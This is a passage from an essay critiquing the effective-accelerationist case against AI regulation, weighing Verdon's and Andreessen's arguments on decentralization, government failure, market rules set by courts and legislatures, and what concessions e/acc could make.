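This argument is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but much weaker against ordinary safety rules. A country can require tests or make developers pay for damage, as it already does with medicines and aircraft, without policing what people do at home. If the rules cost companies business abroad, that is a reason to keep compliance cheap or seek agreements with other countries, but it doesn't prove that tyranny is the only alternative to leaving technology unsteered.

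Verdon's remedy also has dangers. He wants everyone to own a personal AI, so that nobody has a great advantage, and trusts that defenders with good AI will stop attackers. Wide ownership would make a dictatorship harder to establish. But if one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and the defenders would have to stop all of them. Whether wide access is safer depends on how easily AI can defend against the attacks it makes possible, and that may be very different for computer viruses and biological ones.

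Later in the interview he said that he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance with central control is important. Because very little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, he wants only a "few bits of control" to come back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that AI may eventually need some regulation but thinks it is best to have none "until we figure out" how the technology works.

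This is a significant concession, but counting bits is a poor way to limit power. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A planner who sets a million prices, each at one of about a thousand levels, sends ten million bits. An official who decides whether to allow each of ten new AI models sends ten, and an order to stop all AI development takes only one. Verdon can fairly reply that enforcing that order would take an enormous amount of surveillance. But then what matters is how hard a rule is to enforce, and rules that apply to a handful of companies with huge data centres are fairly easy to enforce. The Federal Reserve also does much more than set an interest rate. It inspects banks, tells them how much capital to hold and tests whether the largest could survive a crisis.

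His criticism of governments is harder to dismiss. He argues that bad habits tend to bankrupt companies but don't stop governments from carrying on. Voters also have little reason to learn about policy. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious. If an official approves a dangerous medicine, newspapers will report on its victims, but patients who are dying because a good medicine was delayed rarely know that the delay is the cause.

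However, buyers know no more than voters about harm to strangers, and they have even less reason to find out because they won't suffer it. Voters can at least replace a government without closing down the country. Both voters and buyers make predictable mistakes, so the sensible comparison is between particular rules and particular markets.

### The rules of a market

Leaving technology to the market also requires somebody to use force. A data centre belongs to its owner because police will remove anyone who breaks in, and a contract for chips is worth signing because a court will enforce it. When a new technology arrives, somebody has to decide how these rules apply to it. In June 2025, for example, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on authors' books without their permission, but could not lawfully keep a library of pirated copies. Refusing to rule would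 also have been a policy choice, because it would have left the authors without a remedy.

Preventing regulation can require even more central power than imposing it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. If the ban had become law, Congress would have overruled all fifty state legislatures, which is awkward for a movement that praises variety and local knowledge.

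Verdon wants to extend the US Constitution to protect "synthetic speech" under the First Amendment and to create a right to AI computing modeled on the Second Amendment's protection of gun ownership. Judges could then strike down AI laws that most voters supported. Such rights might be a good idea, as many limits on majorities are, but adopting them would be a deliberate collective choice about how a technology develops, which is a form of steering.

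A defender of e/acc can answer that a chess referee enforces the rules without choosing the winner. That is a fair distinction, and Hayek relied on it when he separated general rules from commands. But somebody still has to choose the rules, and different rules favour different people. Stronger copyright, for example, favours authors over AI companies. People can't settle which rules to adopt by saying that one set leaves things alone.

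This also answers part of the critics' charge. A country that understood the risks, voted for very light rules and could change its mind later would have exercised its choice, perhaps unwisely, rather than given it up. People delegate decisions to doctors and pilots every day without losing control of their lives, because they can usually find another doctor and the law holds doctors and pilots to certain standards. The charge of abdication is most convincing where nobody asked the people affected, or where they won't be able to reverse the decision.

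### What e/acc could concede

Andreessen could accept nearly all of this and keep most of his programme. He could say that free markets are a policy, that people should judge it by its effects on human beings, and that the evidence still favours very few rules. He could support liability for harm to strangers and publish in advance what kinds of damage would change his mind. But he would have to give up the claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder, because he would be admitting that it might sometimes save lives.

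Hsu suggested to Verdon that his opponents would accept as much variety as possible if they could reduce the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. Verdon replied that they "can't make that trade", because the rare events that produce great inventions would disappear along with the disasters. But start-ups already depend on a similar trade in limited liability law, which caps investors' losses but not their gains. The parallel is imperfect because limited liability moves some losses to creditors and victims instead of preventing them. Still, it shows that a rule can treat very bad and very good outcomes differently, and that capping the worst losses can encourage people to experiment.

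The Notes leave even less room for concessions. If the growth of intelligence matters more than what people want, a public that voted to slow AI down would be wrong, however carefully it had considered the question. Someone could hold that view and still respect the vote, as people often do when they lose an election, but they would then be treating the will of the universe as advice that the public is free to refuse.

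In practice, Verdon acts as though people can influence the course of technology. In the *Manifold* interview he said that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He described posting as many as 100 times a day to shift public opinion, because opinion shapes policy, and said that his side had won for now. He also aims to "steer the tech tree" toward machines less centred on human beings. People who want to steer it the other way can use the same methods and can also pass laws.
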